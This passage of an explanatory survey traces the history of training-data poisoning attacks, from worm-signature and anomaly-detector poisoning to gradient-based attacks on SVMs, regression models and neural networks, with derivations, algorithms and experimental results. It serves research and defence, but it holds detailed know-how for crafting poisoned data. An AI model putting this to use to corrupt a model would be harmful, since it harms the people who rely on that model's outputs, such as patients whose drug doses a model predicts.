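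Mason, a co-author of the 2004 report, thought the dictionary attack was very similar to the one described there, and wrote that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. His observation is some evidence that spammers weren't using mass dictionary attacks, which would fill many inboxes with strange and very long messages. It is little evidence about focused attacks, since a SpamAssassin developer would have had no reason to notice a few hundred messages sent to one company before a tender.

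### Misleading worm-signature generators

A worm is a program that spreads by sending copies of itself to vulnerable machines. Polygraph, a research system from 2005, examined captured network traffic and produced a signature, a set of byte strings that a filter could use to recognise and block a worm. It learned from two labelled pools of traffic, one suspicious and one innocuous, so it was a supervised learner in the broad sense. Its simplest method, the conjunction learner, built the signature from the strings common to all the suspicious samples, and the filter blocked any traffic that contained all of those strings.

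Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, defeated this method, which they had invented, using only correctly labelled samples. In one version of the attack, every copy of the worm carries 400 unnecessary strings, and all 400 end up in the signature. The worm then leaves out one string, and the filter no longer recognises it. When the learner captures a new copy and corrects the signature, the worm leaves out another string. In a simulation with a million vulnerable machines, an ordinary shape-changing worm infected about 0.5% of them before a correct signature stopped it. With the extra strings, it infected 33%, even though the simulation assumed that new signatures reached every filter instantly. The attacker has to control both the training samples and the later inputs. NIST's taxonomy treats this combination as unique to backdoors.

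Newsome and colleagues also designed an attack on Polygraph's Bayesian method, which adds up evidence much as a spam filter does. The attacker picks a set of strings that occur together in a small share of ordinary traffic, perhaps 5%, and puts some of them in each copy of the worm. Ordinary traffic that contains the full set then scores higher than the worm, so any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks that traffic. The researchers suggested that a spammer could do the same with the vocabulary of job offers, but did not test this on a spam filter.

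In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) let the attacker also get harmless traffic into the suspicious pool. A single sample without the worm's essential strings removes them from a plain conjunction. This is consistent with Kearns and Li's proof that learners of such rules tolerate very little noise when they use only positive examples. To avoid this problem, Polygraph first groups similar samples, giving priority to pairs whose shared strings are rarest in innocuous traffic. Perdisci and colleagues' worm exploits this grouping by sending a decoy with every copy of itself. The decoy lacks the essential strings but shares random ones with that copy. The random strings are rarer than the essential ones, so Polygraph pairs the copy with its decoy and generates a signature that matches only those two.

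Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate a suspicious pool that was 80% noise. With one decoy per worm copy, which is 50% noise, the decoys defeated its Bayesian method in 90% to 100% of trials. But a defender needs only one of Polygraph's three methods to work, and all three failed together in 44% of trials in one series and 20% in another. With two decoys per copy, these rates rose to 62% and 85%. Perdisci and colleagues ran the trials on their own reconstruction of Polygraph because its code was not public.

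Attackers could also make a signature generator block legitimate traffic. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a system that identified infected machines by looking for network scanning and derived blocking rules from what those machines sent. The attacker's machine scans the network so that Autograph flags it as infected, then sends imitations of legitimate requests, and Autograph generates rules that block the real ones.

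### Detectors that learn without labels

Some early poisoning experiments targeted anomaly detectors rather than supervised classifiers. These detectors learn what normal traffic looks like from unlabelled data and raise an alarm when traffic deviates from it. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector designed to spot attacks on a large network, such as floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service. The detector used principal component analysis to find the directions in which traffic across the network's links varied most, and treated variation in those directions as normal.

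The attacker prepares by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along the route they intend to flood. This makes traffic on the route more variable, so the detector comes to accept large swings there and is less likely to notice the flood. The attacker can also increase the chaff slowly over many weeks of retraining. Huang and colleagues report results for weekly increases of 1% to 15%. Increases of 5% or 15% made the detector miss significantly more attacks within a few weeks, while smaller increases took much longer but were harder to notice. The chaff doubles in five weeks at 15% a week, and in about 70 weeks at 1%.

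Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, revisited the detector that Barreno and colleagues had analysed in 2006, a sphere centred on the average of its data. That detector kept every data point, so the number of poisons an attacker needed grew exponentially with the distance the centre had to move. A detector that has to keep up with changing traffic must discard old data. If its average always covers $n$ points and each new point replaces an average one, each poison at the edge of the sphere moves the centre by $1/n$ of a radius. With $n = 100$, a shift of two radii takes 200 poisons, compared with at least 639 for a detector that starts with 100 points and keeps everything.

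That calculation assumes that the attacker supplies all the new traffic. Kloft and Laskov showed that an attacker who controls only a limited share can move the centre only a limited distance, however long the attack lasts. Honest traffic pulls the centre back more strongly the further it moves. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the points and the detector accepts all the honest ones, the two forces balance on average at a distance of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can hold the centre only about 0.05 radii from its starting point, and moving it by a full radius requires half of all traffic. In experiments with real web requests and exploits, the measured shifts closely matched Kloft and Laskov's bounds.

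## The 2012 attack on support vector machines

Researchers had designed the attacks on SpamBayes and Polygraph by hand. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed how to find damaging data by calculation. Their attacker inserts an ordinary example with the wrong label, calculates how the trained classifier would change if that example moved slightly, moves it in the most harmful direction, and repeats. Nelson had previously worked on the attack on SpamBayes, and Laskov on the attack on the detector that averages its data. In 2022 the paper won the Test of Time award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning.

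### How a support vector machine learns

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. In its simplest form, it gives each input $x$ a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and predicts the sign of the score. The vector $w$ sets the direction of the decision boundary, and the offset $b$ sets its position. When more than one boundary separates the training data, the SVM uses the one furthest from the nearest training points. This distance is called the margin.

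Real classes often overlap, so training lets points fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, at a price. The price is the hinge loss,

$$\max(0,\; 1 - y f(x)),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. For an input labelled +1, a score of 2 costs nothing. A score of 0.5 costs 0.5, even though the prediction is right, and a score of −1 costs 2. The loss has no ceiling, so one badly misfitted point can cost as much as many slightly misfitted ones. Training minimises

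$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)).$$

The first term favours a wide margin, and the constant $C$ sets the weight given to violations. A small $C$ means strong regularisation, which favours a simpler rule even if it doesn't fit every training point.

The trained $w$ is always a weighted sum of the training points, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. The dual weight $\alpha_i$ measures how hard point $i$ pulls on the boundary. Each weight lies between 0 and $C$, and the two classes' weights add up to the same total, so $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. The weights divide the training set into three groups:

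| Group | Position | Dual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | Beyond the margin, $y f(x) > 1$ | 0 |
| Margin points | Exactly on the margin, $y f(x) = 1$ | Between 0 and $C$ |
| Error points | Inside the margin or misclassified, $y f(x) < 1$ | $C$ |

Deleting a reserve point would not move the boundary. Despite the name, an error point may be correctly classified, like the one above with a score of 0.5.

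### The attacker's goal

Biggio and colleagues' attacker inserts one poison, $x_c$, with a label $y_c$ that they fix in advance. The victim then trains on the clean data and the poison together. The attacker has a validation set of clean examples and wants the retrained SVM to have the highest possible hinge loss on it:

$$\max_{x_c}\; L(x_c) = \sum_k \max(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)).$$

The classifier depends on where the poison is, hence the subscript on $f_{x_c}$. This is the bilevel problem from the first section with a single poison. The attacker wants to maximise the number of errors, but that number changes in jumps and usually has no slope to follow, so the attack instead maximises the hinge loss, which has a slope.

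### The idea in one variable

A simpler model shows how the attacker finds the slope. Suppose the victim fits a line $y = wx$ by least squares. The clean data have $\sum x^2 = 10$ and $\sum xy = 10$, so $w = 10/10 = 1$. The attacker inserts one point with the fixed label −1 at a position $x$ of their choice. The fit becomes

$$w = \frac{10 - x}{10 + x^2}.$$

At $x = 1$ this gives $w = 0.82$, and at $x = 3$ it gives $w = 0.37$. The derivative at $x = 1$ is −0.24, so the attacker knows without trying it that increasing $x$ lowers $w$.

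An SVM has no such formula for its trained parameters, but it does have conditions that the trained parameters must satisfy, and these are enough. In the line fit, the condition is that the squared error has zero slope:

$$w(10 + x^2) - (10 - x) = 0.$$

This must hold wherever the attacker puts the point. If $x$ changes, $w$ has to change in whatever way keeps the left side at zero. Differentiating the condition gives

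$$\frac{dw}{dx} = -\frac{1 + 2xw}{10 + x^2},$$

which at $x = 1$ and $w = 0.82$ is again −0.24. The attacker needed only the current value of $w$, which they can get by training the model once.

The attacker multiplies two slopes to find how moving the poison changes the damage. If their validation data resemble the clean data, the squared error on them rises by $10(w-1)^2$ as $w$ moves away from 1. At $w = 0.82$, the slope of this error with respect to $w$ is −3.6. Multiplying it by −0.24, the slope of $w$ with respect to the poison's position, gives +0.87, so moving the poison right increases the damage.

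Where the attack ends up depends on where it starts, because a slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood. On the right, $w$ falls to about −0.02 at $x \approx 20.5$, and moving further right brings it back towards zero. An attacker who started at $x = -2$ would follow the slope left and push $w$ down towards zero, without reaching the slightly lower values on the right.

### The same calculation for an SVM

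Cauwenberghs and Poggio had already differentiated the SVM's optimality conditions in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, in order to add training points one at a time without retraining from scratch. Biggio and colleagues used the same technique to calculate how the solution changes when a training point moves.

Write $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j (x_i \cdot x_j)$ for the similarity between two points, with a sign that depends on whether their labels agree. The amount by which point $i$ clears the margin is then

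$$g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1 = \sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j + y_i b - 1.$$

In a trained SVM, $g_i$ is zero for every margin point, and $\sum_j y_j \alpha_j$ is zero too.

Now the attacker nudges the poison along one coordinate, by so little that no training point changes group. Reserve points keep a weight of 0 and error points keep a weight of $C$. Take the case in which the poison is itself an error point, so that its own weight $\alpha_c$ also stays at $C$. Only the margin points' weights $\alpha_s$ and the offset $b$ can respond, and they must respond in a way that keeps every margin point exactly on the margin. With $\partial$ for the rate of change as the poison moves, this means

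$$Q_{ss}\,\partial\alpha_s + y_s\,\partial b + \alpha_c\,\partial Q_{sc} = 0, \qquad y_s^{\top}\partial\alpha_s = 0.$$

There is one equation for each margin point plus one more, and the same number of unknowns. Written as a single system, they are

$$\begin{bmatrix}Q_{ss} & y_s\\ y_s^{\top} & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial\alpha_s\\ \partial b\end{bmatrix} = -\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix}\partial Q_{sc}\\ 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

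The attacker solves this for $\partial\alpha_s$ and $\partial b$ by inverting the matrix on the left. That matrix is the same for every coordinate, so one inversion per step is enough even if the poison is an image with hundreds of pixels.

The last stage is to substitute this into the validation loss. Validation points beyond the margin have no hinge loss and drop out. Each of the others contributes $-g_k$, so

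$$\partial L = -\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\left(\alpha_c\,\partial Q_{kc} + Q_{ks}\,\partial\alpha_s + y_k\,\partial b\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the poison's direct effect on the score of validation point $k$. The other two capture the effect of the rest of the classifier adjusting to the poison's new position. The formula printed in 2012 lacks the leading minus sign, which is needed if the attacker is maximising the loss. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) includes the sign in its simplified version of the formula. It also gives the general method, which applies to other models whose training ends where the loss has zero slope, as in the line fit.

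### A worked example with four points

Let $C = 1$, and suppose the clean training set has two points labelled +1, at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), and one labelled −1, at (−1, 0). The attacker inserts a poison point labelled −1 at (0.5, $h$). If $h$ is not too large, the trained SVM scores an input $(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_1 - h x_2$. The points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are margin points with a weight of 0.5 each. The point at (0.5, 0) and the poison point are error points with a weight of 1 each.

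The boundary is vertical when $h$ is 0 and tilts as the poison point moves up. Suppose the attacker's validation set is a single point at (0.5, 2) labelled +1. Its score is $0.5 - 2h$, so it is classified correctly at $h = 0$ and wrongly at $h = 0.5$. Its hinge loss rises by 2 for each unit the poison point moves up.

The attacker should move the poison straight up, because the loss has zero slope sideways. The poison's direct pull would raise the loss by 0.5 for each unit it moved right, but the weights of the two margin points rise to keep both points on the margin, and this cancels the pull exactly. An attacker who calculated only the direct pull would waste part of every step moving sideways.

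In the example, the poison point changes group at $h \approx 1.22$, where the boundary has tilted so far that the point lies on its own margin. Beyond that value, it is a margin point, its weight falls below 1, and the tilt starts to shrink. An attacker who still relied on the slope from before the change would overshoot.

### Curved boundaries

SVMs can also learn curved boundaries if the developer replaces the dot product $x_i \cdot x_j$ with a kernel, a function $K(x_i, x_j)$ that equals the dot product of the two points in some other, usually larger, feature space. The boundary is flat in that space and curved in the original one. The SVM uses only the kernel values, so it doesn't have to compute the features.

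The attack formula depends on the poison only through kernel values, so the attacker only needs the kernel's slope with respect to the poison, $x_c$. This slope is $x_i$ for the linear kernel, which is the ordinary dot product, and $\gamma K(x_i, x_c)(x_i - x_c)$ for the RBF kernel, $K(x_i, x_c) = e^{-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|x_i - x_c\|^2}$. This let Biggio and colleagues move the poison in the input space, for instance by changing pixels. Earlier attacks on non-linear kernels, including Kloft and Laskov's, could only specify where the poison should lie in the feature space, and an attacker may be unable to make an input that maps there.

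The kernel also affects how far from the data the attacker should place the poison. Under the RBF kernel, a poison point far from all the others has almost zero similarity to each of them, so it loses its influence. Under the linear kernel, an error point twice as far out contributes twice as much to $w$. Greater distance does not always help the attacker, as the four-point example shows, but Biggio and colleagues found that the loss could keep rising as the poison moved outward and described the error surface as unbounded. They therefore restricted the poison to a box around the data, which is natural for images because every pixel has a minimum and a maximum value.

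### The algorithm

The full attack works as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy a point from the class under attack and give it the other label. This is the starting position of the poison.
3. Update the SVM to include the poison.
4. Compute the slope of the validation loss in every coordinate, and move the poison a small fixed distance in the steepest direction. If it leaves the allowed box, bring it back to the edge.
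5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss barely improves.

For step 3, Biggio and colleagues used Cauwenberghs and Poggio's method, which gradually raises the new point's weight from zero while adjusting the other weights so that the optimality conditions still hold. Whenever a point reaches the edge of its group, the method moves it to another group. The result is exactly the SVM that full retraining would produce.

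The distance in step 4 is small because the slope is valid only while the three groups stay the same, and it is hard to predict how far the poison can move before one of them changes. A common alternative is to try several distances and keep the best, but each trial requires another update of the SVM, which Biggio and colleagues thought might take too much computation for large steps. Demontis and colleagues later searched for the best distance, with up to 20 trials per step, which reduced the number of steps.

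The attack's success also depends on where the poison starts. The whole slope is proportional to the poison's own weight $\alpha_c$, so the attack stops if that weight is zero. This may happen if the poison starts too close to the region where its label would be correct and becomes a reserve point. Even a good start leads only to a local peak of the loss, which may not be the highest. Research on this problem continues, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies global optimisation to the corresponding problem for another linear classifier.

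### Two clouds of points

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack in two dimensions, where they could check it against brute force. They drew two classes from round Gaussian distributions centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with 25 training points and 500 validation points in each. For the brute-force check, they placed a poisoning point at every position on a grid, retrained the SVM each time, and mapped the resulting loss and error.

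With the RBF kernel, the attack reached a good local maximum of the hinge loss, where the classification error was also highest in the mapped area. With the linear kernel, it ended at a corner of the box. The maps of hinge loss and classification error looked alike, which supports using hinge loss as a stand-in for classification error. The experiment confirms that the derivation works for one example of each kernel, on a problem small enough to check.

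### Handwritten digits

The main experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs with $C = 1$ to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each SVM learned from 100 training images, and the attacker measured the damage on 500 validation images. The researchers measured the final error rates on MNIST's test images of the two digits, which the attacker did not use.

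In the runs shown in the paper, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each poisoned image gradually became a blurred mixture of its original digit and the digit it was labelled as. A 7 labelled "1" lost some of its bend and looked more like a 1, a 9 labelled "8" became rounder at the bottom, and a 4 labelled "0" gained a faint ring around its edge.

These were selected runs, which the paper called exemplary. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explained in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that they had run the attack from five starting points for each pair of digits and kept the best result. A real attacker with a validation set could do the same, so restarting is a fair part of the attack. But the figure shows a good outcome on a particular training set and gives little information about the average outcome.

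In a second experiment, Biggio and colleagues inserted several poisons one after another, optimising each with the earlier ones already in place, and averaged the error over many random choices of training and validation images. The error rose steadily with the share of poisons. Without restarts, the attacker needed at least 4% to 6% of the training data to reach the 15% to 20% error that one poison had caused in the selected runs. Results varied a lot between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets.

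The paper compares the attack with simply mislabelling an image. Every attack starts with a mislabelled copy of a randomly chosen clean image, so the error at the first step shows how much harm that copy does unaltered. By the last step the error was much higher in all three examples, so most of the damage came from altering the image. However, an attacker with full knowledge could also try every available image with the wrong label and insert the most harmful one, and the paper has no results for that stronger form of mislabelling.

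### Attacking without the victim's data

Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the victim's training data, which they admitted is generally unrealistic. They suggested that an attacker could use surrogate data instead, but in 2014 they still left testing this to future work.

Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers on 500 images of the digits 8 and 9, built up to 125 poisoning examples against surrogate models, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The examples often worked on models they had not been designed for. They worked best when the surrogate was about as strongly regularised as the victim, so an attacker would benefit from knowing or guessing the victim's regularisation strength.

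In some cases, poisons designed on a surrogate did more harm than poisons designed on the victim. Demontis and colleagues explain that gradient ascent can reach a better peak when the loss surface is smoother. This weakens an argument that Biggio and colleagues made for assuming full knowledge, that it reveals the maximum error an attacker could cause. Even with full knowledge, gradient ascent may not find the best possible poison, so the measured error may be below that maximum.

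In the same experiments, poisoning did less harm to an SVM trained with $C = 0.01$ than to one trained with $C = 100$. This fits the formula, because $C$ caps the weight of every training point, including the poison. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues also suggested limiting a single point's influence by replacing the hinge loss with one that stops growing beyond a certain value. Training would then be harder, because the problem would no longer be convex and the optimizer could get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one.

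### Larger training sets

One poison among 100 clean images is 1% of the training data, and 100 points only loosely constrain a boundary in 784 dimensions. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2012 attack on two of the same digit pairs (4 and 0, 9 and 8) with 400 training images and 1,000 validation images, averaging over five runs. Accuracy still fell steadily as they added up to 100 poisons, and it fell further when regularisation was weak.

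They also tested an attack that doesn't need the gradient. It places each poison where the clean examples of one class are densest and gives it the other class's label. It needs no access to the training set and never retrains the victim. On these digits it did about as much damage as the 2012 attack, or more when regularisation was weak. It produced 100 poisons in about 11 seconds, while the 2012 attack took between 123 and 168 seconds. For linear classifiers, calculating the gradient may therefore not gain the attacker much. The comparison is another reason to doubt that gradient ascent finds the most damaging data possible.

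In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya and colleagues object to evaluations that use only a small sample of MNIST. They compared four newer attacks on several standard datasets, adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data. The best of the four raised a linear SVM's error by only 2.4 percentage points on the digits 1 and 7, from 1.2%, but by 31.9 points on Enron, a spam dataset, from 2.9%. The four attacks performed similarly on most datasets, so the increase in error depended far more on the dataset than on the attack.

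Suya and colleagues linked the difference to two properties of the data. The first is the distance between the classes relative to their spread, measured across the decision boundary. This ratio was 6.25 for the digits and 1.18 for Enron. The second is how far out a poison may lie relative to the distance between the classes, and this limit was much larger for Enron. Poisons have little effect on well-separated classes if the attacker must stay within a small range of values, as with pixels. Both properties correlated with the damage across datasets, but the study did not establish that they cause it.

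These results make it unlikely that poisoning 1% of the training images would generally add 10 or more percentage points to a digit classifier's error. The newer attacks poisoned three times as large a share of the training data and added about a quarter as much error. The attacks and training settings also differed, but the small training set is a likely reason the 2012 effect was so large.

### Labels and real objects

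The 2012 attacker also chooses the poison's label, and the attack depends on that label being wrong, at least at first. Biggio and colleagues called this an important practical limitation. The attack may fail where other people assign the labels, as in spam filtering, whereas the earlier attacks on SpamBayes needed only correctly labelled messages. The blurred digits are less obviously mislabelled than an ordinary 7 labelled "1", but Biggio and colleagues did not test whether a person checking the labels would have accepted them.

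The attacker must also turn the poison's features back into a real object, which can be hard. It is easy for digits, because the features are the pixels, and any list of 784 values in the allowed range is an image. But the features of an email or a program are word counts or other summaries, and there may be no working email or program with the features the attacker calculated.

In a 2014 experiment on evading malware detection, Biggio and colleagues described each PDF file by how often certain keywords occurred in it. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF, which raises the counts, but removing objects may corrupt the file. The researchers therefore allowed the counts only to increase. For features that are harder to turn back into a real object, they suggested editing the object itself at every step so that its features come as close as possible to the calculated ones. They did not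 try this for poisoning, and their poisoning experiments used only artificial points and digits.

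## Optimised poisoning of other models, from linear regression to neural networks

The 2012 attack on support vector machines relies on a condition that the trained parameters must satisfy, and those of many other models satisfy a similar one. From 2015, researchers applied the method to logistic regression, linear models that select features, and models that predict numbers. Neural networks were much harder to attack this way.

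### Teaching a learner the wrong model

A teacher picks examples that lead a student to the right idea. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treated the poisoner as a teacher with a bad lesson. Their attacker first chooses the parameters $w^*$ that the victim should end up with, then looks for altered training inputs $X$ that minimise

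$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w_X - w^*\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|X - X_0\|^2,$$

where $X_0$ is the original data and $w_X$ is what the victim learns from $X$. The first term measures how far the victim still is from the wrong model, and the second how much the attacker has changed. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and finds the slope by differentiating its optimality conditions, as in 2012. Mei and Zhu required the learner's objective to be convex, which means that its loss surface has a single valley.

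They ran the attack on two classifiers. One was an SVM trained on 1,600 wines with 11 measurements each, which the attacker wanted to predict quality from alcohol content alone. The other was a logistic regression spam filter trained on 4,601 emails, which the attacker wanted to ignore the word "credit". Both attacks produced the chosen model and changed the data less than simpler methods did, with effort scores of 370 against 515 for the wines and 232 against 390 for the emails. The attacker modified existing examples rather than inserting new ones, and could alter all of them. The results therefore show how small a change to the data can produce a particular model, but not how much accuracy an attacker can destroy by altering only a few examples.

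In a third experiment, the best attack depends on how effort is measured. A straight line fitted to the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year falls by about 0.1 days a year between 1900 and 2000. The attacker wants to flatten this line by changing the recorded numbers. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack adjusts the whole record gradually, from removing about five days in 1900 to adding about five in 2000. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last year. With 101 yearly points, this means adding about 170 days of ice to that year. The total change is smaller than the roughly 255 days in the gradual attack, but much easier to spot.

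### Corrupting the choice of features

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked three linear methods that differ in how they penalise large weights. LASSO penalises the weights' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero and so selects a subset of the features. Ridge regression penalises their squares, which shrinks the weights but rarely sets any to zero. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

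Xiao and colleagues trained models to detect malware in PDF files from how often each of 114 keywords occurred. They used 300 files for training and 5,000 for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. When the attacker inserted 75 poisons, 20% of the enlarged training set, LASSO's error rose from about 2% to 20%. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random training files and flipping their labels did much less harm. Poisons designed on a separate sample of 300 files worked about as well as those designed on the victim's own data.

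The selection of features was easier to corrupt than the predictions. Xiao and colleagues compared the top 30 features before and after poisoning, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance, which here is about 8 of the 30. With less than 5% poison, or at most 15 files, LASSO's index fell close to zero. Developers often choose LASSO because it copes well with random noise, but poisoned files all shift the model in the same direction. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge was more resistant because it spreads its weights over more features, so each training point has less effect on the ranking.

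### Predicting numbers instead of classes

In regression the correct answer is a number, so an attacker can gradually adjust both the answer and the input, whereas a classification attacker fixes the poison's label and moves only the input. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, adjusted both to attack ordinary least squares, ridge, LASSO and the elastic net. They took 1,400 records from each of three datasets, which covered house prices, loan interest rates and doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They used a third of the records for training, and poisons made up 4% to 20% of the training set.

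In the worst case, poisoning raised the mean squared error by a factor of 155.7, which corresponds to a typical error about 12 times larger. The damage varied with the data. For LASSO on house prices, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the best attack reached a mean squared error of 0.369 at a 12% budget, so predictions were typically off by about 60% of the price range. On the loan data, even a 20% budget brought the error only to 0.038. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that poisoned points do more harm when the clean data lie close to a straight line, because the attacker can then place them further from the rest.

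The choice of what to optimise also mattered. On house prices, with a 20% poisoning budget, an adaptation of Xiao and colleagues' method produced a squared error of 0.054. Optimising the poison points' target values as well as their features did not increase the error (0.052). When the attacker optimised both and measured the damage on separate validation data instead of the training data, the error rose to 0.369.

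For warfarin, a 20% poisoning rate changed LASSO's predicted dose by at least 93% for three quarters of patients, and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. These figures are described as averages in the paper's introduction but listed as quantiles in its table. At an 8% rate, the predicted dose changed by at least 75% for half the patients. These doses are only a model's outputs, and a doctor might well question one several times the usual size.

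Jagielski and colleagues also built a much simpler attack. It draws random points that resemble the training data, pushes their features to the edge of the allowed range, and sets each point's target value to whichever extreme, 0 or 1, fits the model worst. On the house data, this took about a tenth of a second, while the optimised attack took more than five minutes. The simpler attack was usually less effective, but it did 11% more damage on one combination of model and dataset.

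### Why neural networks resist the method

For all these models, the attacker computes how the trained parameters respond to a poison $x_c$ from

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter changes as any parameter changes. The line fit from the previous section has one parameter, so $H$ is the single number $10 + x^2$.

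For a network with $p$ parameters, the matrix is $p \times p$, and the time needed to invert it grows with $p^3$. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, attacked a small digit classifier with about 450,000 parameters. Its matrix has about 200 billion entries and would fill some 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. Some methods solve the equations without storing the matrix, but the formula still assumes that training has reached a point of zero slope, and developers usually stop training a network before that.

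A network's loss surface also has many valleys, and two training runs on the same data can end in different ones if they start from different random parameters. The formula describes how the bottom of one valley shifts when a poison moves, but it cannot predict which valley the victim's next run will reach. A poison that harms the attacker's copy of the network may therefore be harmless to the victim's.

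### Running training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues got round the matrix by differentiating the steps of training instead of its end point. Gradient descent repeatedly updates the parameters by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step depends slightly on the poison, so the attacker can add up the poison's effect over all the steps, working from the last to the first. Storing every intermediate $w_t$ would take too much memory for a large network. The attacker therefore reconstructs them on the way back by undoing each update. This method, back-gradient optimisation, had already served to tune training settings.

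The line fit shows that the attacker can stop training early and still learn which way to move the poison. With the poison at $x = 1$, full training gives $w = 0.82$, and moving the poison changes $w$ at a rate of −0.24. Starting from $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.05, three steps of gradient descent reach $w = 0.74$, and differentiating those steps gives a rate of −0.17. Five steps give −0.22.

The method worked on small models. In one experiment, the target models learned to recognise spam from 100 emails, and the attacker had full knowledge of the models. When poison made up 15% of the training data, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and the error of a network with ten hidden neurons rose to 25%. On a ransomware dataset, the small network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

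The attack had little effect on the larger network. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 and inserted ten optimised poisons, which raised the error slightly but not significantly. Ten poisons optimised against logistic regression on the same task raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Poisons designed for logistic regression had no effect on the network. The paper's conclusion that a small fraction of poison can significantly compromise neural networks therefore rests on the ten-neuron model.

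This experiment cannot show whether the network was hard to poison or the attack was poor at finding good poisons for it. Muñoz-González and colleagues called it a proof of concept and left a systematic test for later. In 2020, *MetaPoison* attributed the failure to the method, which it described as effective on simple models but not on deep networks.

### Tracing one prediction back to one training image

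Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, started from a different problem, finding the training examples responsible for a given prediction. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The same calculation estimates the effect of altering an example. If an attacker changes training input $x$ by a small amount $\delta$, the loss on a test input changes by approximately

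$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_w L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\big[\nabla_x \nabla_w L(z)\big]\,\delta,$$

where $z$ is the training example with its label, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the target with its correct label, and $n$ is the number of training examples. Reading from the right, the alteration changes the pull that the example exerts on the parameters. $H^{-1}$ converts this into a shift of the parameters, given the resistance of all the other examples. The first gradient converts that shift into a change in the target's loss. Koh and Liang point out that the attack is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 one, but here the attacker looks at a single test image instead of a whole validation set.

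They made the calculation feasible by approximating $H^{-1}\nabla_w L(z_{\text{test}})$ without building $H$. They also checked the estimates on a convolutional network that had not finished training. The predicted effects of removing individual training images had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured effects of removing them and training further. The network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

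Koh and Liang attacked a classifier that tells dogs from fish. They built it from Inception v3, a large public image network, by freezing every layer but the last and training that layer on 900 images of each animal. This is transfer learning, and the trained part is a logistic regression with a single best solution. The frozen layers only supply the features, but the attacker still has to differentiate through them to learn which pixels to change.

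The classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of these 591 targets, the attacker altered one of the 1,800 training images in up to 100 small steps, keeping its label and retraining the last layer after each step. This flipped the prediction on 335 targets (57%). Altering two images per target flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. (Shafahi and colleagues' feature-collision attack later reached a 100% success rate on the same task with one poisoned image per target.) In another test, one altered image flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog.

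Koh and Liang required each poisoned image to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, so the changes were invisible. Saving the image in a standard 8-bit format would undo the attack, so a real attacker would need to supply unrounded values or allow larger changes. In feature space, however, the changes were large, comparable to the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, so a defender who inspected the features might notice them.

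The attack changes the training image in a direction in which the other images hardly vary, so they do little to counteract its effect. Koh and Liang expected the attack to get harder as the training set grows. The best images to alter were ambiguous ones, such as a photograph containing both a dog and a fish, because the model was already unsure of them and they had more influence on its parameters.

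### Lowering a whole network's accuracy

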